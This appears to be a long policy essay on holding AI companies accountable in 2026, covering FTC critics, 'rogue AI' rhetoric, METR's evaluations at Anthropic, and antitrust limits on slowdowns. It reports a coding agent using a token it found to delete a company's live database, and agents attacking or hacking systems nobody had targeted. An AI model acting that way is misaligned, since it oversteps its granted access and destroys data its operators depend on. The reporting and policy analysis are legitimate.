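Under President Biden, Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, Khan wrote on X that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous, untested or defective products, and that "we shouldn't let discussions about new legal regimes distract" people from that. Khan also wrote that existing laws have no exemption for AI (quoted in Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*).

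Khan's claim is narrower than those made in 2023. Khan sees the design of new law as the distraction, which includes pacing but also licensing, new agencies and much else. Khan did not call the risk imaginary or accuse anyone of deliberately creating a distraction. Soon afterwards, Khan made the same case in an op-ed, arguing that the laws needed to restrain the big AI companies already exist (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*).

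The same day, Alvaro Bedoya, another former FTC commissioner, called the threat of human extinction a "hyperbolic strawman" that was helping to justify "a cartel of billionaire AI companies", Wright reported.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, gave the fullest version of the argument two weeks later in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Teachout wrote that AI companies have been saying they are on track to build "illegally dangerous products", and then asking for special treatment because the products are so dangerous. According to Teachout, they have asked for immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and federal rules that would override state rules. Teachout argued that new regulators are easier to control than old laws, and that immunity could be worth trillions of dollars. Teachout also allowed for innocent explanations. Many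 of these companies grew out of an internet industry that had broad legal immunity for thirty years, and people trained in forecasting and threat modelling often know little law.

This argument is stronger than the 2023 one because it holds even if the warnings are true. Gebru and colleagues thought the catastrophe was a fantasy, so readers who took it seriously had a reason to dismiss their argument. Teachout can accept Amodei's warnings. A prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer would want to hear a chief executive say that a product might do terrible damage.

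Teachout's list includes requests that would have very different effects. If the government let Anthropic and OpenAI agree on a speed limit, anyone their models harmed could still sue them, because the exemption would cover only the agreement. Federal rules that override state law could damage accountability much more, since they might remove the law that such a lawsuit relies on. A critic who objects to those rules need not object to a speed agreement on the same grounds, although there may be other good reasons to distrust rivals who want to coordinate.

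Doubts about the companies' motives crossed party lines. In mid-September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, questioned the sincerity of firms that ask for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### Does talk of speed hide the people who choose it?

The claim that talk of speed makes AI sound as if it advances on its own seems odd at first, because asking a company to stop something assumes that it can. The signatories of the 2023 open letter, for example, called on "all AI labs" to pause.

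The signatories were less direct in the passage that Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced, where they asked "Should we automate away all the jobs" and whether "we" should develop nonhuman minds. Most people were not developing such minds, so "we" attributes to everyone a decision that a few companies were making, which also draws attention away from those companies. The signatories did turn to the labs a few lines later, so the letter only partly supports the critics.

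The language of racing is better evidence for this argument. Developers usually explain why they do not slow down by pointing to one another, as Musk and Leo Gao of OpenAI did. The payoff table for two companies has the same structure. Teachout parodied the message as a plea to stop the companies from acting on their own "compulsions".

A strong incentive doesn't remove responsibility, however. A factory may save money by dumping waste in a river, whatever its competitors do, but courts don't usually accept that as an excuse. Khan made this point too. Wright reported that Khan cited a 1934 Supreme Court decision against competition in which companies lose business unless they copy a practice they feel morally bound to avoid. Under that reasoning, whoever starts a dangerous race could be held responsible for starting it. Courts don't have to accept the comparison, but it returns attention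 to whoever made the first risky move and those who matched it.

It is more accurate to say that AI advances by itself than it was in 2023, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. This was Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down. The description becomes more accurate as AI does more of the research, but people still buy the chips, start the training runs and decide how much supervision to provide. Automation reduces the number of people who make these decisions, so responsibility should become easier to trace at the top of a company, even as it becomes harder to trace inside a particular model.

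### "Rogue AI" and the language of agents

Calling an AI system "rogue" can also draw attention away from a company, even if nobody is discussing speed. Someone who says "the agent went rogue and deleted the data" is blaming the software.

Ferguson attacked this way of talking at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that he said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he was chairman. Ferguson argued that when somebody tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that AI companies had claimed their systems escaped human control, but that audit trails (records of what a system was told and what it did) later showed the systems following instructions. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*,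 summarized his message as a warning that the human operators are responsible.

Gebru and colleagues had made nearly the same point about language three years earlier, from the opposite end of the political spectrum. The point had more practical weight coming from Ferguson, because he runs an agency that can investigate companies. But Brinsa noted that none of it was law. Ferguson was describing how he would like to treat such cases.

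Ferguson's factual claim is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, though they could both be true. If a company tells an agent to get the highest possible score on a test, and the agent breaks into another computer because that would help, the agent has followed its instruction and also done something nobody asked for. An audit trail of that incident would support either account.

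In an interview on 4 October, reported in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Khan said that chief executives were proclaiming that their agents had gone rogue, while news reports suggested that the companies were "very much on notice that their systems could act like this". Such notice is a better basis for holding companies responsible because it applies even if the agent disobeyed. Similarly, the owner of a dog that has bitten three people cannot defend himself by saying that the dog acted on its own, since that is why he should have kept it on a lead.

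Ferguson's position is closer to Khan's than it looks, because both depend heavily on what the company knew beforehand. In September 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service whose tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a provider is not liable merely because somebody might use its product to deceive people. As Brinsa summarised the dissent, the provider must know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalled that Ferguson also warned against chilling innovation. Outsiders can rarely learn what a company knew from a press release. They need somebody with the power to demand internal documents, which is one reason Bovens's forum has to be able to ask questions.

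An accident in April 2026 shows what the word "rogue" can leave out. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. Brinsa described what followed:

- The agent looked for a way around the problem and found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file.
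- It used the token to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database.
- The backups were stored close enough to disappear as well. The whole thing took about nine seconds, and no person had to confirm anything.
- Afterwards the agent produced a written confession that listed the rules it had broken.

Most headlines called the agent a rogue AI, and it did break PocketOS's explicit safety rules. But it never exceeded the access people had given it. Somebody had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the cloud provider's platform deleted everything without requiring a second confirmation.

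The case is a problem for Ferguson's argument because the agent did not follow its instructions. It is equally a problem for the simple claim that builders are responsible, because at least four companies were involved: Anthropic trained the model, Cursor made the agent, PocketOS deployed it, and the cloud provider allowed the deletion. "Identifiable people" built and released all of these products, but identifying them does not settle how to divide the blame.

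It is unclear which company the headlines protected. A PocketOS customer who reads that an AI went rogue may forgive PocketOS and blame Anthropic. Had the headline been "Company leaves master key in file", readers would hardly have thought about Anthropic. Talk of rogue AI might therefore protect deployers at the expense of developers, or alarm the public so much that it protects nobody. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same facts, describing the agent as an actor to one and as a tool to the other, and asking how much each company should pay. Without such results, it is reasonable to suspect, but not to assume, that agent language lowers the blame people put on a system's maker.

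### What people worry about after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about limited attention more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

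Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about AI's immediate risks, another read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, or how serious they would be.

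If existential-risk stories crowd out concern about present harms, people who have just read five of them should rate present harms lower. The table shows the estimated effects of reading the existential-risk headlines.

| What participants rated | Study (2024) | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
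| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the values upwards.

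As expected, people who read headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing existential harm. The effect on their views of immediate harm was mostly small and in the same direction, and only the February result is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in May. The fall is less than 5% of the scale's width, but it is in the direction the diversion argument predicts and only just misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June study partly to see whether the earlier findings would hold, and this one did not. A rough calculation from the June figures puts the true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. However, half of the May participants were British, and each rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate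 harms, whereas the June participants rated all of them. The June result deserves more weight, but a small effect in some groups remains possible.

Participants in every group in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, as Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

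The experiments test one part of the diversion argument, but not the part that most worries its supporters. Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people were, not whom they blamed, and a participant could stay worried about biased hiring software but forget to ask who sold it. The headlines were about catastrophe, not a pause. The questionnaire also asked directly about immediate harms, which reminded participants of them. A newspaper reader gets no such reminder when a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests on the front page. Narayanan and Kapoor were complaining about policy debates and resources. Senators face far more competing demands than survey participants do, so reactions to five headlines provide little evidence about how senators spend their time.

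Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give a different reason to doubt that talk of extinction distracts much from other worries. They argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see themselves in the story. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction stories hold the public's attention too weakly to crowd out much else. Advocates of a pause would also have reason to talk about present harms, which would make the two campaigns sound more alike. But this evidence, too, is about the public, and a few executives and officials who take extinction seriously could set a legislature's agenda without public mobilisation.

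### Asking for a slowdown and for liability

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, lawmakers who responded to it called for both liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). They wanted more restriction than Amodei had proposed, and more accountability as well. The 2023 letter had also listed liability among the measures to pursue alongside a pause, so supporting a slowdown does not require dropping the issue.

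Five days later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, mocked AI executives for warning of the end of the world and then asking for an antitrust exemption "as a reward". He suggested instead making them liable for what their bots do. Marcus (2026) quoted Hawley's post with approval in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*. In Hawley's case, the executives' talk of speed prompted a demand for accountability, the opposite of what one would expect from the diversion argument.

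Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, worried instead that calls for liability would divert attention from regulation. He had noticed people on the "technolibertarian right", including the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, calling for liability and then using it as an argument against regulation. Marcus supports liability but doesn't think it is a reason to oppose regulation. He pointed out that aviation has both, and that commercial flying would not be safe without the rules on design and other matters that apply before any crash. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added cars, drugs and financial services as further examples.

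People can use almost any remedy to divert attention from another. Calls to leave AI to the courts can delay rules about training, just as calls for a speed limit can delay a lawsuit. This is a problem when someone offers a remedy as a replacement for others, but the critics of 2026 mostly offer theirs as additions. Teachout wants new safety laws on top of existing ones. Khan said on 4 October that "Congress needs to legislate", and compared AI with railways, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Read together with the September post, the position amounts to saying that Congress should act but prosecutors should not wait for it.

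In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Hawley asked at a Senate hearing why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies, and proposed a new federal right to do so. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing laws had gaps. Hawley asked whether he really thought lawsuits would be slower than Congress. The debate about speed had clearly not kept liability from being discussed. Yet more than three years later Hawley was still asking for companies to be made liable, so something other than a lack of discussion must have been holding the idea back. Lobbying, disagreement over the details and the general slowness of Congress are all plausible reasons.

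### The FTC investigation and what caused it

Bolt (2026) reported in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* that the FTC was investigating several leading AI companies by 30 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. The most prominent debate yet about slowing AI had barely begun when the regulator started asking companies about possible deception and harm to consumers. This timing appears to count against the argument that debating speed diverts attention from responsibility, but it may not refute it.

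The order of events is weak evidence, because the debate and the investigation may share a cause. Amodei gave the attacks by a swarm of agents as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The same attacks would give a consumer-protection agency a reason to act even if Amodei had written nothing.

Other events in those weeks could also explain the timing. In late September OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian public health system, and ABC News reported a public backlash. Ferguson had been sceptical of the companies since at least the middle of the month and spoke in Austin on the 25th. Khan, Teachout and Hawley had all been demanding that somebody enforce the law. If their pressure helped bring about the investigation, people making the diversion argument could fairly reply that attention returned to responsibility because they demanded it.

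Testing the claim about diversion would also require knowing how much enforcement there would have been in September 2026 if nobody had proposed a slowdown, which nobody observed. There might have been none, because the essay frightened officials into action, or the FTC might have acted in July. One investigation is compatible with either possibility.

Khan doubted that the investigation would achieve much. Reports of investigations by this administration deserve "a huge grain of salt", Khan said, because Ferguson had made clear that President Trump alone decides what the agency does. An inquiry that a president can call off at any time might end without findings or penalties, in which case it would be weak evidence against the claim that the companies escape responsibility.

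The FTC's records could help show whether Amodei's essay prompted the investigation. If staff were already drafting questions to the companies in August, the essay did not prompt it. If they began on 14 September and cited the essay, the call for a slowdown probably led to accountability sooner. Either way, the records would not show what Congress might have done with the hours it spent debating the pace of AI development.

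## Who sets the pace when developers propose it

Even if a slowdown doesn't distract from AI companies' responsibility, it could still be bad for the public if those companies write the terms. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, made this criticism of Amodei's plan in September 2026. He granted that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but thought that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic would revise any part that got in its way. Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

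Amodei himself had conceded part of the problem. Anthropic's safety reports already run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). Amodei proposes giving outsiders access to the company.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Amodei's embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training processes are safe. Suppose a company promises to test each new model for dangerous behaviour before its own staff start using it. Outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise, but an evaluator with a company laptop can compare the date of the test with the date staff got access.

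Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), gave more of the terms:

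- The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.
- METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can make METR remove information in certain categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of how its models are built.
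- METR can describe these redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

METR had much weaker rights when it started. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found.

Anthropic chose METR, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement. It also chose SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture's independence is open to question because it and Anthropic announced a commercial partnership in December 2025.

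Anthropic has proposed a stricter way to appoint evaluators across the industry. Under an earlier framework for legislation, which The Decoder described in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a rating and assignment system would match evaluators to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient one. Until such a system exists, each company chooses its own evaluators.

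### Bank supervisors and Enron's auditor

Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Karpf answered that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring fails without government oversight and the threat of very large fines. A bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave, and their agencies can order it to stop a practice, fine it and remove its executives.

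Karpf thought a better comparison was the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. His argument starts with pay. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors were offering top engineers eight or nine figures. If evaluators earn similar salaries, Karpf expects the money to come from people who are deeply invested in Anthropic, which would make the evaluators dependent on the industry's backers. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, he expects them to eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, which gives them a reason not to annoy the company.

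The comparison with Andersen fits METR poorly in one respect, because METR takes no fee from Anthropic that it could lose. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, so a harsh audit would have put that income at risk.

Payment by the supervised company also does less damage if the company cannot refuse to pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its money from compulsory fees on those banks. A waiting period can partly address the revolving door between supervisors and the companies they supervise. After Enron, Congress made senior members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top financial job at the company they had audited. Anthropic and METR could agree on a similar waiting period now.

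Legal power does not guarantee good supervision, either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had found many of the problems and had the power to act, but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

Karpf's point about legal force is strongest against Anthropic's current voluntary arrangement. In September, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere, and in November he included them among five principles for legislation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make such evaluators compulsory for frontier labs. Karpf would still object that Amodei wants the government to impose whatever Anthropic already does. That is a fair reason to examine a bill's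 details closely, but hardly a reason to oppose compulsory evaluators, which his own comparison with banks supports.

### How independent METR is

METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, including from foundations and individuals, and that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models ("significant free tokens") for its evaluations, research and engineering. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove.

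METR's founder, Barnes, has acknowledged that pay is a problem. To judge labs' increasingly complex safety arguments, METR needs people who could otherwise work at those labs, so it has to compete with the labs for staff. Donations let METR hire without charging Anthropic, but they may not be enough to match Anthropic's salaries.

Karpf relied partly on a harsher critic, Gyges (2026), who answered the question in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. Gyges made four main objections:

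1. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself had disclosed, and METR worked from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of them.
2. METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people.
3. Free tokens are worth money, and some of METR's funding may come indirectly from people who have invested in Anthropic.
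4. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

The indirect funding is the hardest of these to assess. Gyges traced a $10 million grant to METR through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, but admitted being unable to prove that anyone intended the money to reach METR. Even if someone did, it is unclear what the donors would gain from a soft report. They might want a harsh one if they fear AI as much as their other grants suggest.

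The power to withdraw access matters more, because it could influence METR even if every employee were honest. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected the design of its pilot assessment. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to drop out without METR telling anyone, which a bank examiner doesn't have to offer a bank.

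Evaluators also lack an agreed standard. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but an evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous can only set their judgement against the company's, and the company can say that reasonable experts disagree.

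### METR's reports of November 2026

On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published two reports that give some idea of how the arrangement works. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

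The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

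That reason makes sense if the goal is to slow the whole industry down, since publishing a recipe for faster research would speed it up. A company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason. Readers can't tell the two motives apart without seeing the evidence, and even METR's staff found much of it open to several interpretations. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

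Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. METR's public disagreement may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic did not give that as its reason. If so, six people had more influence than Gyges expected. But they had no power to make Anthropic act once it had crossed the threshold.

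### A standards body paid for by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, led by the United States, to test frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, Rubio-Licht reported.

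FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates. But the law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the American public to belong to it. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI body that copied only the funding would lack the compulsory membership, penalties and government oversight that make FINRA a regulator. Its tests would be only advisory if OpenAI could fail one, resign from the body and release the model anyway.

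Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Bogen also wanted measurement standards, a way to report failed checks outside the company, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clarity about who is responsible for what.

Elon Musk suggested that rival AI companies, including three or four leading Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. A competitor has a stronger incentive than METR to look hard for faults, but it may also exaggerate them. Few companies would willingly let a competitor examine an unreleased product.

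Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, but developers choose whether to take part. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, published two days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but because testing is voluntary, it was not required to have one.

### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

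The accord between President Trump and the six AI firms has more layers of oversight than Hassabis's proposal but less force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counted four layers, including auditors and company boards. Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to ABC News, Trump described the industry as "self-policing" and, when asked whether the agreement was binding, said it was "morally" binding.

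Lina Khan compared it with the previous decade, when social media companies also suggested that existing laws did not fit their technology and offered to police themselves. She called it "an enormous mistake to repeat that playbook".

The accord could still have some effect. Anthropic cited it, along with Amodei's essay, when it announced its evaluators. Reporters can ask whether a company has held the audits it publicly promised, and the FTC might too if the company breaks that promise. The White House was also considering making the commitments binding, but until it does, a signatory can skip its audits without breaking the law.

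The table applies Bovens's three parts of accountability to each arrangement, with bank supervision for comparison.

| Arrangement | Must the company explain its conduct? | Who can question and judge it? | What could follow a bad verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors | Yes, by law | Government agencies | Orders, fines, removal of executives |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, while Anthropic keeps its promise | METR, in public, subject to redactions | Bad publicity |
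| A standards body with FINRA's powers | Yes, by law | The body, under a government agency | Fines or exclusion from the market |
| A voluntary standards body | Only if the company submits a model | The body, to the extent that members agree | Bad publicity, if the body publishes results |
| White House accord | To its own board and to auditors | The board and the auditors | Whatever the board decides |

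Bovens counts a ruined public image as a consequence, so METR's arrangement with Anthropic barely passes his test. METR can question the company and publish an unfavourable judgement, and a company about to sell shares has reason to care. But Anthropic can end the arrangement. Under the accord, a board may well dismiss a chief executive who ignores an audit, but boards answer mainly to whoever elects them, and the public has no seat on them.

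### The charge that a joint slowdown is a cartel

In Amodei's second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of AI progress. To critics this looks like a cartel, a group of competitors that agree not to compete. Alvaro Bedoya used the word within a day of the essay's publication. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that firms shape the rules that should restrain them. The two criticisms differ on whether companies or regulators would make the rules, but both critics thought the leading companies would benefit.

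The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* explains regulatory capture with an example from drug approval. If established drug companies designed the approval process for cheap generics, they could make it so expensive that none reached the market. AI safety rules could likewise keep out companies that can't afford a large compliance department.

Whether Amodei's rules would protect the leading company depends on their design. If every developer may improve its models by the same amount each year, the company in front stays in front for as long as the limit lasts. Amodei presented pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But in November he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. If that wait applied only to models beyond the current frontier, it would disadvantage the leader most, because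 everyone behind could use the time to catch up. It would be odd for Anthropic to propose such a rule if it only wanted to protect its lead.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing down AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

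Their case looks weak based on the public statements alone. American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The most specific public promise, Altman's, was about evaluators rather than speed. Private messages in which the companies agreed how fast to train their models would be far stronger evidence.

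Taking the second step would be legally riskier than praising it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, and argued that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to improve their products more slowly because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

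This helps explain why two chief executives who both favour pacing disagreed about the law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Competitors often develop common technical standards lawfully, so companies could probably share test methods or incident reports without a waiver. But Amodei's caution seems justified for an agreement to limit speed.

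In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of the antitrust experts questioned opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would let companies find out in advance which conversations the authorities consider harmless, and courts could still punish the rest. It would offer little reassurance to a company that wanted to agree on a limit to the pace of development, because private plaintiffs such as the subscribers can sue regardless of what a regulator advises.

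Supporters of pacing reply that rivals cannot slow down together without some coordination. In the earlier payoff table, two companies that act separately both race. This is a good argument for a common limit, but Congress could set one for all companies without their having to agree on it among themselves. Companies would need an antitrust waiver mainly if they wanted to set the limit themselves or start before Congress acted.

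The delay is a problem, as Amodei feared in September that swarms of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. The US government handled a similar problem during the pandemic in 2020, when it used the Defense Production Act to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate with one another. The companies got a defence against antitrust claims, but only for what they did under a government-sponsored agreement, and officials took part in their meetings. A temporary arrangement of this kind for AI could let companies slow down quickly without leaving them to decide among themselves by how much.

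### Letting a citizens' assembly decide

Government control would not satisfy people who think the companies already have too much influence in Washington. In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed in the magazine Noema that a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI.

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot, usually with adjustments so that its members resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and interest groups, discuss what they hear and vote on recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a judge met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017 to consider the country's constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended ending it, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum.

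Landemore's proposal goes further than Amodei's because it would have citizens decide on the slowdown itself. Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slowdown would give the public more time to deliberate. In his plan, however, companies and governments would arrange the slowdown.

Giving the decision to people drawn by lot answers Karpf's complaint about motives better than embedded evaluators do, because such people have no shares to sell or election to win. It also takes the decision away from the "unelected tech leaders" whom the signatories of the 2023 letter mistrusted. Gebru and colleagues demanded a say for the people AI affects most. Drawing lots only partly meets that demand, because a random sample of the population would contain very few content moderators or illustrators.

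An assembly would need good information, and much of it belongs to the companies. If Anthropic can redact most of the evidence that METR's experts found useful, citizens meeting for a few weekends would see even less unless a law gave them, or experts working for them, access to it. They would also struggle to approve individual training runs, since a decision might be needed before their next meeting. It would make more sense for them to set the principles, such as how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a company must produce before it goes ahead, and leave a regulator to apply them.

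An assembly could question executives in public and judge their answers, but its verdict would have consequences only if the government gave it the power to impose them or promised to act. A government may not keep such a promise. President Macron told the 150 members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". They finished their work in June 2020, and he rejected three of the proposals within days. The government and parliament weakened many of the others.

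## Rules that attach to the company

A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, but a government that took its advice would still have to write rules and decide who must follow them. *Company-based regulation* applies to a company because of what it is or how much it spends, and covers its conduct as a whole. Large banks are already regulated this way. They must hold capital and admit examiners all year, whether or not they have launched a new kind of loan.

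### The Carnegie proposal

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes the fullest case for treating AI developers the same way. Its sample rule covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Anthropic spent far more than that on computing in a single quarter of 2026. In 2023, when it released its first Claude models, it spent so little that the rule might not have covered it.

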